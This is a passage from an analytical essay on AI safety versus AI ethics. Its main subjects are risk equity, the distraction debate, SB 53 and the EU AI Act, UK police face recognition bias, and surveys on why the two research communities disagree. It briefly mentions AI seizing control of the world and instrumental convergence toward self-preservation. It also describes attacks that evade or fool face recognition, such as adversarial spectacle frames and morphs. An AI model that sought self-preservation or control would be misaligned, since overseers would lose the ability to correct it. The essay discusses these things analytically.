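The last term is positive, so two deaths become more likely, and the chance that nobody dies rises by the same amount. In the extreme case, one person faces certain death and the other is safe, so exactly one person dies. If each faces a 50% risk instead, there is a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does. Someone who mainly wants to avoid two deaths therefore has to accept the unequal risks, because equalizing them replaces one certain death with a gamble on zero, one or two deaths.

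In a large population this conflict can be very small. Replacing the injuries to named people with separate risks gives everyone the same chance of injury, and the number of injuries then has a standard deviation of only about 32. The danger comes from the shared risk, and Keeney's result doesn't apply to it because he assumed that people's risks are independent.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) extended the result to connected risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In one of their examples, two people have independent risks of 4/8 and 2/8, so both die with probability 1/8. A planner then gives each of them a risk of 3/8. The chance that both die can be anything from 0 to 3/8, depending on the correlation between their risks. If the planner can make that correlation low enough, equalizing the risks also makes a double death less likely.

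For AI, this is another reason to avoid having ten million people depend on one system. But using many systems wouldn't help against an AI that could take control of the whole world, because everyone would still be affected together.

Surveys offer little guidance on which preference a government should follow. Hammerton and colleagues reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) that most people chose the certain loss of one unidentified life over independent risks with the same expected loss, which suggests they wanted to avoid catastrophes. Most later studies found the opposite. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, 3 show them avoiding it and 3 are mixed.

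The wording of the question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the question stated the options as deaths, 78% of participants chose a gamble that might save everyone over 400 certain deaths. When it stated the same options as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. These surveys are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of how people would weigh extinction.

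### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some AI ethicists think that safety researchers do damage just by talking so much about extinction. They argue that attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to speculative disasters can't help people AI is harming now. Some critics add that focusing on future AI helps technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead.

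Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the amount of attention for AI's problems is fixed, more for safety means less for ethics. But a frightening story about extinction might also make people take all of AI's problems more seriously, including the ethical ones. He cites an early study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics received considerably more attention and resources in the months after extinction warnings were widely reported in spring 2023. ChatGPT's popularity may have caused much of that increase, so the study doesn't show that the warnings helped.

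Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test how headlines about AI affect public opinion. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants saw five, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

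The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points.

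One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the larger third experiment the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. (A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment is compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points.)

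So reading a few headlines about extinction probably doesn't make people care much less about bias. But the distraction argument is also about budgets, researchers' careers and legislators' time, which these experiments didn't measure. If a foundation has $10 million for all AI risks, any money it spends on extinction is unavailable for other risks, whatever the public thinks. Testing that part of the argument would require tracking how funders and governments change their spending over several years.

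The complaint seems to come mostly from one side. Häggström, who says he works mostly on safety, found few safety researchers calling for less work on ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort papers from both fields and found only 32 written mainly to discredit the other field. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be among them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for removing the boundary between the fields. They would count all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, as AI safety, and judge each project on its merits. No one could then dismiss a project because of its label, but people would still disagree about whether its merits depend on the total harm it prevents or on whom it protects.

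### Small harms that could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh gives a reason why the two standards might sometimes favour the same work. On the usual view, an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms could gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

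In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, AI has flooded the world with convincing fakes, made mass surveillance routine and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news riot instead of cooperating. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

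Accounting for how risks interact could change their ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an enormous cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening each year. A healthy society would fail to recover from one such attack in 1,000, and a society weakened by mistrust and unemployment from one in ten. The yearly chance of permanent collapse is then 1 in 100,000 for the healthy society and 1 in 1,000 for the weakened one. An analyst who estimated the harm from mistrust, unemployment and cyberattacks separately and added the results would miss most of the danger, because it comes from the combination.

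Critics can object that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is and calls for simulations and better monitoring. The hypothesis justifies studying how harms interact, but it doesn't yet justify ranking any particular social harm alongside extinction.

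Fairness researchers may also not want to rely on it. A woman who is turned down for a job because of a biased hiring system has a complaint even if civilization is in no danger.

### Two standards in law

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes closer to the total-harm approach. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage) apply to single incidents. One incident that killed 51 people could therefore count, while 100 separate incidents that killed 50 each, or 5,000 in total, would not. A law based strictly on expected harm would treat the second case as far worse. The thresholds also leave out most of the early damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

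The European Union's AI Act gives more weight to who bears the harm. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, they will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, however few people it could harm. They must describe which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer and what they will do if the harm occurs.

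This duty was supposed to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery will follow on August 2, 2028.

The EU AI Act also covers large-scale dangers. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public safety. If a benefits office's software wrongly cut off 1,000 disabled claimants, their losses wouldn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Article 27 of the EU act would require the office to consider the danger to disabled claimants before using the software.

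## Police face recognition judged in three ways

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software performs very well on average in tests, but it returns innocent people from some groups far more often than from others, and its main public test included nobody trying to fool it.

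### From guessing gender to finding a face

Much of the concern about bias in face software goes back to *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced between men and women and between people with darker and lighter skin. They used programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii to classify the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

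Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall but wrong about 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The other two programs were each wrong about nearly 35% of darker-skinned women. None of the three was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Megvii's program did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones, so a test that included only men would have found no problem with it.

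*Gender Shades* tested programs that classify faces as male or female, not programs that identify people. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match two photos of her, so the paper's error rates don't measure how often police searches go wrong.

In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. For many algorithms, false positives (matches between two different people) were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. They were usually most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, although some Chinese algorithms produced few false positives on East Asian faces. Missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by a factor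 of less than three. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false positives.

NIST now tests new algorithms continually and updates its results online. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, gives a more recent figure, which it attributes to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2025, the top-performing system reportedly produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure is second-hand, and a ratio can be very large when the lower rate is close to zero.

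### A nearly perfect score

The British police algorithm comes from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. The laboratory added one picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, then searched it with the volunteers' other pictures, including selfies and outdoor snapshots.

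Judged by its average, the software was nearly perfect. It ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three it ranked the right face second, and in the third it couldn't process the picture.

But the 99.91% is a bad guide to how often a search helps an investigation, because everyone in the searches behind it was in the database and the pictures were generally good. Real searches are harder, because CCTV pictures can be very poor and some of the people in them may never have had a custody photograph. The pictures in Police Scotland's 3,813 searches in 2023–24, for example, came from sources such as CCTV and crime scenes, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

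### Who gets the false matches

If the person isn't in the database, the software can only return strangers. Police limit this with a threshold, the minimum similarity score for a custody photograph to appear in the results. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose pictures it had left out of the database and counted how often a stranger scored above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all searches | White people | Black people | Black women |
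|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | **9.9%** |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people returned a stranger about 140 times as often as searches for white people. This ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 shrinks the ratio to about 4 but increases the difference between the two groups from 5.5 percentage points to 39. The bias therefore looks smaller when reported as the difference at 0.80 or the ratio at 0.70.

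The errors probably weren't spread evenly among Black women either. The standard error of their 9.9% error rate is about twice what it would be if errors were independent across searches, which suggests that searches using some women's pictures repeatedly returned strangers.

A false match harms the person whose photograph the software returns. Suppose police search for a Black woman who has never been arrested, so the custody database has no photograph of her. The software may return a photograph of somebody else, most likely another Black woman, and officers may then treat that person as a suspect. The woman they are looking for loses nothing and may even escape. A fairness researcher therefore has to count the people in the database who come under suspicion, as well as the searches that go wrong.

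The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. With a threshold of 0.70, Black people made up about 10% of those searched for but 25% of the strangers who came top of the results. For Asian people the figures were 8% and 31%. (The test database had equal numbers of white, Black and Asian people, so the real figures will differ.)

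Who the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. White men were 29% of the strangers at the top of the results when the laboratory assumed that searches of each group were proportional to arrests, but only 4% when it assumed equal numbers of searches for every group. If police searched for Black suspects unusually often, even an unbiased algorithm would bring more innocent Black people under suspicion. Fairness researchers would call this a structural disadvantage.

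Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the hit rate still differed between groups. The hit rate is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the database, and it was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match seldom hurts the person police are searching for, but it may hurt the victim of the crime, and the test doesn't measure that harm.

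### What a lower threshold buys

The same change in the threshold brings a much better trade-off for some groups than for others. Suppose police make 1,000 searches for members of each group, and in 300 of those searches the person is in the database. The table shows what happens, at the laboratory's rates, when police lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80.

| People searched for | Additional people correctly found | Additional searches that return only strangers |
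|---|---|---|
| White | 22 | fewer than 1 |
| Asian | 5 | 28 |
| Black | 37 | 39 |
| Black women | 28 | **69** |
| All volunteers | 21 | 19 |

For white people, the lower threshold adds almost no searches that lead only to strangers. For Asian people, it adds 28 such searches, and police find about five more of the people they want. A police chief who looked only at the bottom row would see about one extra search of this kind for each extra wanted person found, and might well accept that if officers can rule out a stranger quickly.

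These figures apply to clear photographs searched against the laboratory's small database. The real database is about a hundred times as large, so each face has many more chances to resemble a stranger's, and false positives at the same threshold are probably more common. Poor photographs also make it harder to find the right person.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, long before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and the council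 reversed the change.

The accounts differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to "the following month", which could mean October or the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a summary of a later official inspection, says the council told chief constables about the new threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both could be right if the chiefs learned of the bias in September and of the new setting in November. Either way, the stricter setting seems to have lasted only a few weeks.

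The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. But the Home Office reports that, in the laboratory's test, the system found the right person more than 99% of the time at the setting police use. In that test, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds. So police probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or less, where the gaps between groups are large.

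The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, which is 420 fewer in every 1,000 searches. Whether the forces were right to complain depends on how many of those lost results contained the right person. If many did, some crimes went unsolved, but if most would have led officers only to strangers, the higher threshold saved them a lot of work. Results on test photographs suggest that few correct matches would disappear, but blurred CCTV pictures get lower scores, so the real loss could be much larger. The council could have estimated it by running the same searches at both settings and following up a sample of the matches that disappeared.

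The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and in October updated it for publication, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published it in December. The country's data protection regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The affected communities hadn't heard either. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, a statement for the elected officials who oversee police forces, that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

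### Do officers catch the mistakes?

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator has to compare the faces, an investigating officer has to check the result, and police need other evidence before they act. This safeguard, like the bank clerk's approval of draft payments, works only if people really check.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that they sometimes didn't. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* describes face searches as a valuable tool when officers use them properly, but warns that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. About a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, which it doesn't. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, nearly two-thirds couldn't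 recall any training on face recognition in the past year. (Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the survey may not be representative.)

Police forces in England and Wales have to audit 1% of their face recognition searches, but only 12 of the 43 forces showed that they had done so, according to figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Two of the 12 audited the required number and ten audited more. Of the other forces, seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

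The inspectors couldn't establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police forces had reported no such arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but a force that doesn't record why someone became a suspect might not notice one. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites two wrongful arrests in its response to the inspection, including that of a man whom police held for nine hours. Nobody has published how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

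Human checks may also be unreliable even when officers carry them out carefully. The software has searched 19 million photographs for the ones most like the suspect, so a false match will often look very convincing. A search that large is likely to find an innocent man who closely resembles the suspect, and an officer who thinks such a resemblance would be a strange coincidence has overlooked this.

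### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers, in which the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. On Idemia's own scale, the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

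This is good evidence that police face less of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness than they did with the old algorithm. But outside that range, some gaps came back. At a low threshold of 2,010, searches for Black women returned a stranger 9.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for white women, although differences by race and sex at that setting weren't statistically significant. At a high threshold of 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

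Worse pictures would lower the scores of correct matches, and a larger database would raise the highest scores given to strangers. With blurred CCTV pictures and a database of 19 million photographs, there may be no threshold that avoids both missed and false matches. The test also included only 60 Black women. If false matches come mainly from particular faces, finding no false matches among 60 women is compatible with a problem that affects up to about 5% of Black women.

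Big Brother Watch complained in November 2026 that police were still using the old algorithm. The inspectors recommended that the Home Office set up the new national system by December 2027.

### People who want to fool the system

The volunteers in both tests could wear sunglasses and sun hats, but none of them was trying to avoid a match or cause a false one. The results therefore measure performance without an attacker, whereas a burglar who knows about CCTV has a reason to hide his face.

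*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, showed that specially printed spectacle frames could stop a recognition system from identifying the wearer, or make it mistake them for someone else. In the main experiments, the researchers knew exactly how the system worked, and it had far fewer people to choose from than a national database. The results show that such attacks are possible, but not that a burglar could easily use one against British police.

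Simple disguises can also defeat face recognition. In 2020, NIST drew masks onto photographs and found that even good algorithms from before the pandemic failed to match masked faces 5% to 50% of the time. Developers then adapted, and later algorithms did much better.

People can also alter their photographs before posting them. Fawkes, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues released in 2020, makes small changes to people's pictures to protect them from unwanted recognition. The following year, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reported that newer recognition systems could defeat this kind of protection. Someone who has already posted a picture can't change it when a better system comes along, so whoever has the newest software has an advantage.

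In 2023 NIST tested 82 programs that try to detect masks, printed photographs and other tricks in front of a camera, and none caught every type. NIST has also tested detectors for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces so that both match. Some were almost perfect on morphs from software they had trained on, but their detection rate could fall below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. These detectors are an example of what Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia".

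A realistic threat model for police searches would let the attacker control the picture from the crime scene but not the custody photographs, which officers take themselves. A suspect can cover his face. Investigators also search with images from social media and doorbell cameras, so someone with a grudge could send police an altered picture, hoping to get an innocent person into the results. Checking where a picture came from would help only against the second attack.

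Lowering the threshold can help security but harm fairness. Disguises lower the score of a correct match, so someone worried about evasion may want a lower threshold. With the old algorithm, that would bring many more innocent Black and Asian people under suspicion.

### Which remedy to choose

An engineer who wants to improve the average would first find out how many searches lead police to the right person and how much officer time the searches take. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much face searches helped solve crimes. With that information, police could set standards for picture quality and stop making searches that almost never succeed. This would probably reduce false matches too, but the average could be very good even if most of the remaining false matches were of Black women.

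A fairness researcher would set the threshold based on the group with the most false matches, publish the results for every group and keep the stricter setting until the new algorithm was ready. This protects the people at greatest risk of wrongful suspicion, but police also find fewer of the people they are looking for, and some of the victims they fail as a result will belong to the same groups. Police could set a different threshold for each group, but officers would then have to judge an unknown person's race from a blurred picture and treat suspects differently because of it.

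Someone concerned with attacks would hire people to test the system with disguises and altered pictures, much as Redwood hired people to attack its classifier. A system that passed could still return the wrong person when nobody was trying to fool it.

The rule that a match is never enough for an arrest helps with all three problems because it limits the harm any single error can do, though it can't undo the harm to someone questioned about a crime they had nothing to do with. It is also the remedy that requires the least new work, since it already exists. The inspectors' findings are a reason to enforce it now, through training and complete records, instead of waiting for a better algorithm.

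### Objections to accurate surveillance

A correct match counts as zero loss under all three standards. Some critics think this leaves out the most important harm, which is that the police can identify anyone.

Live cameras, which scan people as they walk past, are the clearest example. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* mentions that Essex Police recorded one false match in 383,000 scans. That error rate is tiny, but nearly all of those scans must have been of people the police had no reason to look for. More accurate cameras would not help someone who stays away from a protest because she doesn't want the police to know she was there.

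Liberty, another civil liberties group, wants the law to ban live face recognition unless police can show a serious need and get independent authorization. It also wants legal limits on searches of stored photographs. Police can answer that these searches are sometimes less intrusive than the alternative. Before they had the software, they often had to publish a suspect's picture and ask the public for a name, which exposed him to people he knew. The inspectors also found that the public generally supports these searches, but majority support only weakly answers a complaint about how minorities are treated.

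The database also includes custody photographs that police have kept for longer than the rules allow. Computer Weekly quotes estimates by two official biometrics commissioners, one of "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully held pictures and the other of "probably several million". Deleting them would protect the people pictured from both false and correct matches. Big Brother Watch might accept face searches if the law restricted them as it restricts the use of DNA and fingerprints.

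## Whether disciplinary training explains the disagreement

An engineer, a security specialist and a fairness researcher who read the same reports on police face recognition could each choose a different fault to fix first. One possible explanation is that they learned different ideas of failure as students and kept them when they started working on AI. A cryptographer learns that one practical attack breaks a cipher, however many messages it has kept secret. A machine-learning engineer learns to report an error rate on a test set. A lawyer learns to start with the person who has a complaint, such as the women who sued General Motors, and a sociologist learns to ask which groups keep losing.

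The history of the fields only roughly fits the idea that disciplinary training explains the disagreement. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), AI ethics grew out of subjects such as algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while AI safety has roots in control theory. But philosophers also did much to start AI safety, and two of the inventors of the fairness criterion multicalibration, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, had worked on cryptography. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions for every group that a limited computation can pick out, much as a cipher has to resist every efficient attacker. Their training may have shaped the form of this guarantee without determining which people they wanted to protect.

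### How far apart the communities are

Habits like these would last longer if the communities rarely worked together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, among authors with at least two papers in their sample of 6,442. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither field.

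This method could exaggerate the split. The language model had to classify each paper as safety, ethics or neither, with no category for both. A bigger problem is that each author's label came from the keywords in their own papers. Suppose two people have each published two papers, one of which they wrote together. Half the evidence for each person's label comes from the same paper, so they will often get the same label even if their other papers have nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't remove this effect.

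Other errors could hide a split between the two communities. The safety keywords include "testing", so a paper on testing hiring software for racial bias could count as mixed. That may partly explain why 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, which is surprisingly high for communities that supposedly have little contact.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, though their abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Shuffling the labels only lowered the figure to 86.4%, so it mostly reflects a few people having many co-authors. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were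 slightly easier to reach from safety than from their own field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,555 papers as ethics or safety by their source. They counted every paper from two ethics conferences as ethics, and took the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. This leaves out fairness papers from general machine-learning conferences, where the multicalibration paper appeared. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

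The 95.4% of papers that "did not engage" scored below 3 on both scales. A paper that cited the other field in passing got a 2 for engagement, so it could easily be among them. About two-thirds of the papers never mentioned the other field, and more than a quarter mentioned it but still counted as not engaging. The researchers also scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

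Neither study compares safety and ethics with another pair of fields. Specialists in speech recognition and robotics may ignore each other just as much without disagreeing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that none of the 59 papers that seriously connected the two fields dealt with robustness or adversarial attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that didn't connect them. Almost none of the safety papers included methods that involve affected people in design. Either different training or different jobs could produce this pattern.

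### What influential machine-learning papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) labelled the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. The papers date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts*, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which used the 2021 preprint.

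*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) concludes that even a technical value such as accuracy isn't politically neutral. Training might matter here because an engineer who learned that a good model is an accurate one may not notice that she has chosen to count every error equally.

But "performance" can include accuracy under attack or for the worst-off group, so the 87% doesn't measure average-case reasoning. Researchers may also pursue high scores because conferences reward them, regardless of their training. Birhane and colleagues found that these papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities, which could also influence the values in the papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of study to other parts of computer science. The researchers plan to check whether values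 correlate with funding sources and seniority, which would help separate these explanations.

### Similar training, opposite forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Field (2025) points out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. Technical training can't easily explain a disagreement between three people with such similar expertise.

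Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience or graduate training. The table shows how far three groups agreed with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
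|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups disagree about what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it, but hardly at all about whether safety work is a waste of time. Field describes two clusters of beliefs: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who expects AI to be a tool they can switch off has less reason to plan for the worst outcome, whatever they studied. Bristow and colleagues also consider the likelihood of uncontrollable AI arguably one of the root disagreements.

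The survey is a weak test, though. Only about 10% of the people Field invited replied, and those most interested in safety may have been the most likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Field also grouped people by their current work, not their degree, and didn't include a comparison group of lawyers or social scientists.

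Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology and one was a news story that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None clearly changed people's opinions, although the effect of a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of several years at university.

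### Money, politics and moral theory

Employers and funders could also keep the communities apart. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert. A lawyer who joins an AI safety institute may soon ask the same questions as her colleagues. Many ethics researchers believe safety has received too much money and political influence, which some safety researchers dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, but didn't study these factors.

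Häggström suggests a political explanation, which he calls speculative. He thinks many AI ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalized groups, so they find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. Critics of AI safety similarly argue that its researchers are mostly highly educated white men from rich countries who overlook harms unlikely to happen to them. Both theories might be partly true, but each explains why the other side is mistaken without first showing that it is.

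Moral theory is a more promising explanation. Bristow and colleagues associate safety mainly with utilitarian values and ethics with prioritarian or egalitarian ones, which roughly matches the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. Moral theory explains the technical standards less well. Utilitarians rank risks by an average, yet many safety researchers test systems on the worst input, and they do so because they predict that something will search for it, not because of a moral principle.

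### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary". People who agree about the risk of extinction from AI may disagree about whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, or whether AI firms have too much power. The two camps also leave out security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and people who want AI to progress as fast as possible. In a 2023 public debate over whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun, who wants fast progress, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Max Tegmark.

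The division between safety and ethics still describes some real differences, as Bristow and colleagues accept. But a study that sorts everyone into one or the other can't reveal a third group, and it may group together a fairness researcher who proves theorems and one who interviews benefit claimants, as if they had the same training. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) instead examines a dispute about knowledge between functionalists, who test a model largely in isolation, and constructivists, who pay more attention to the people and institutions around it. People can learn either view at university, so this explanation overlaps with the one about training.

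### An experiment on training and forecasts

None of these studies measures whether people reason about the average or the worst case. Co-authorship shows who works together, and a survey about AGI shows what people expect. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by giving people from different fields the same report on a bank's payment software and asking which failure they would fix first.

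| Failure | Yearly losses | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 100,000 customers lose $10 each | $1 million |
| Mistakes in the minority language | 5,000 customers lose $200 each | $1 million |
| A possible attack | 1% chance of a $100 million theft | $1 million |

Someone who cares only about expected loss has no reason to prefer one repair to another. If cryptographers mostly choose to repair the weakness to attack and sociologists mostly choose to repair the minority-language mistakes, something other than expected loss is influencing them. The researchers could then increase the loss from ordinary mistakes until each person switched, to measure how strong the preference was.

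Before answering, a random half of the participants in each field would read a forecast that the software will keep drafting payments for a clerk to approve. The other half would read that it will soon run accounts by itself. If the forecast affects people's choices much more than their field does, differing forecasts explain the disagreement better than disciplinary training does.

Nobody can assign people to degrees at random, but the researchers could question the same students in their first and final years. If future cryptographers already choose the attack in their first week, they probably picked a subject that suited the way they already reasoned. If the difference between subjects grows by the final year, training becomes a more likely cause. Tracking graduates who later change fields would help show how much employers matter.

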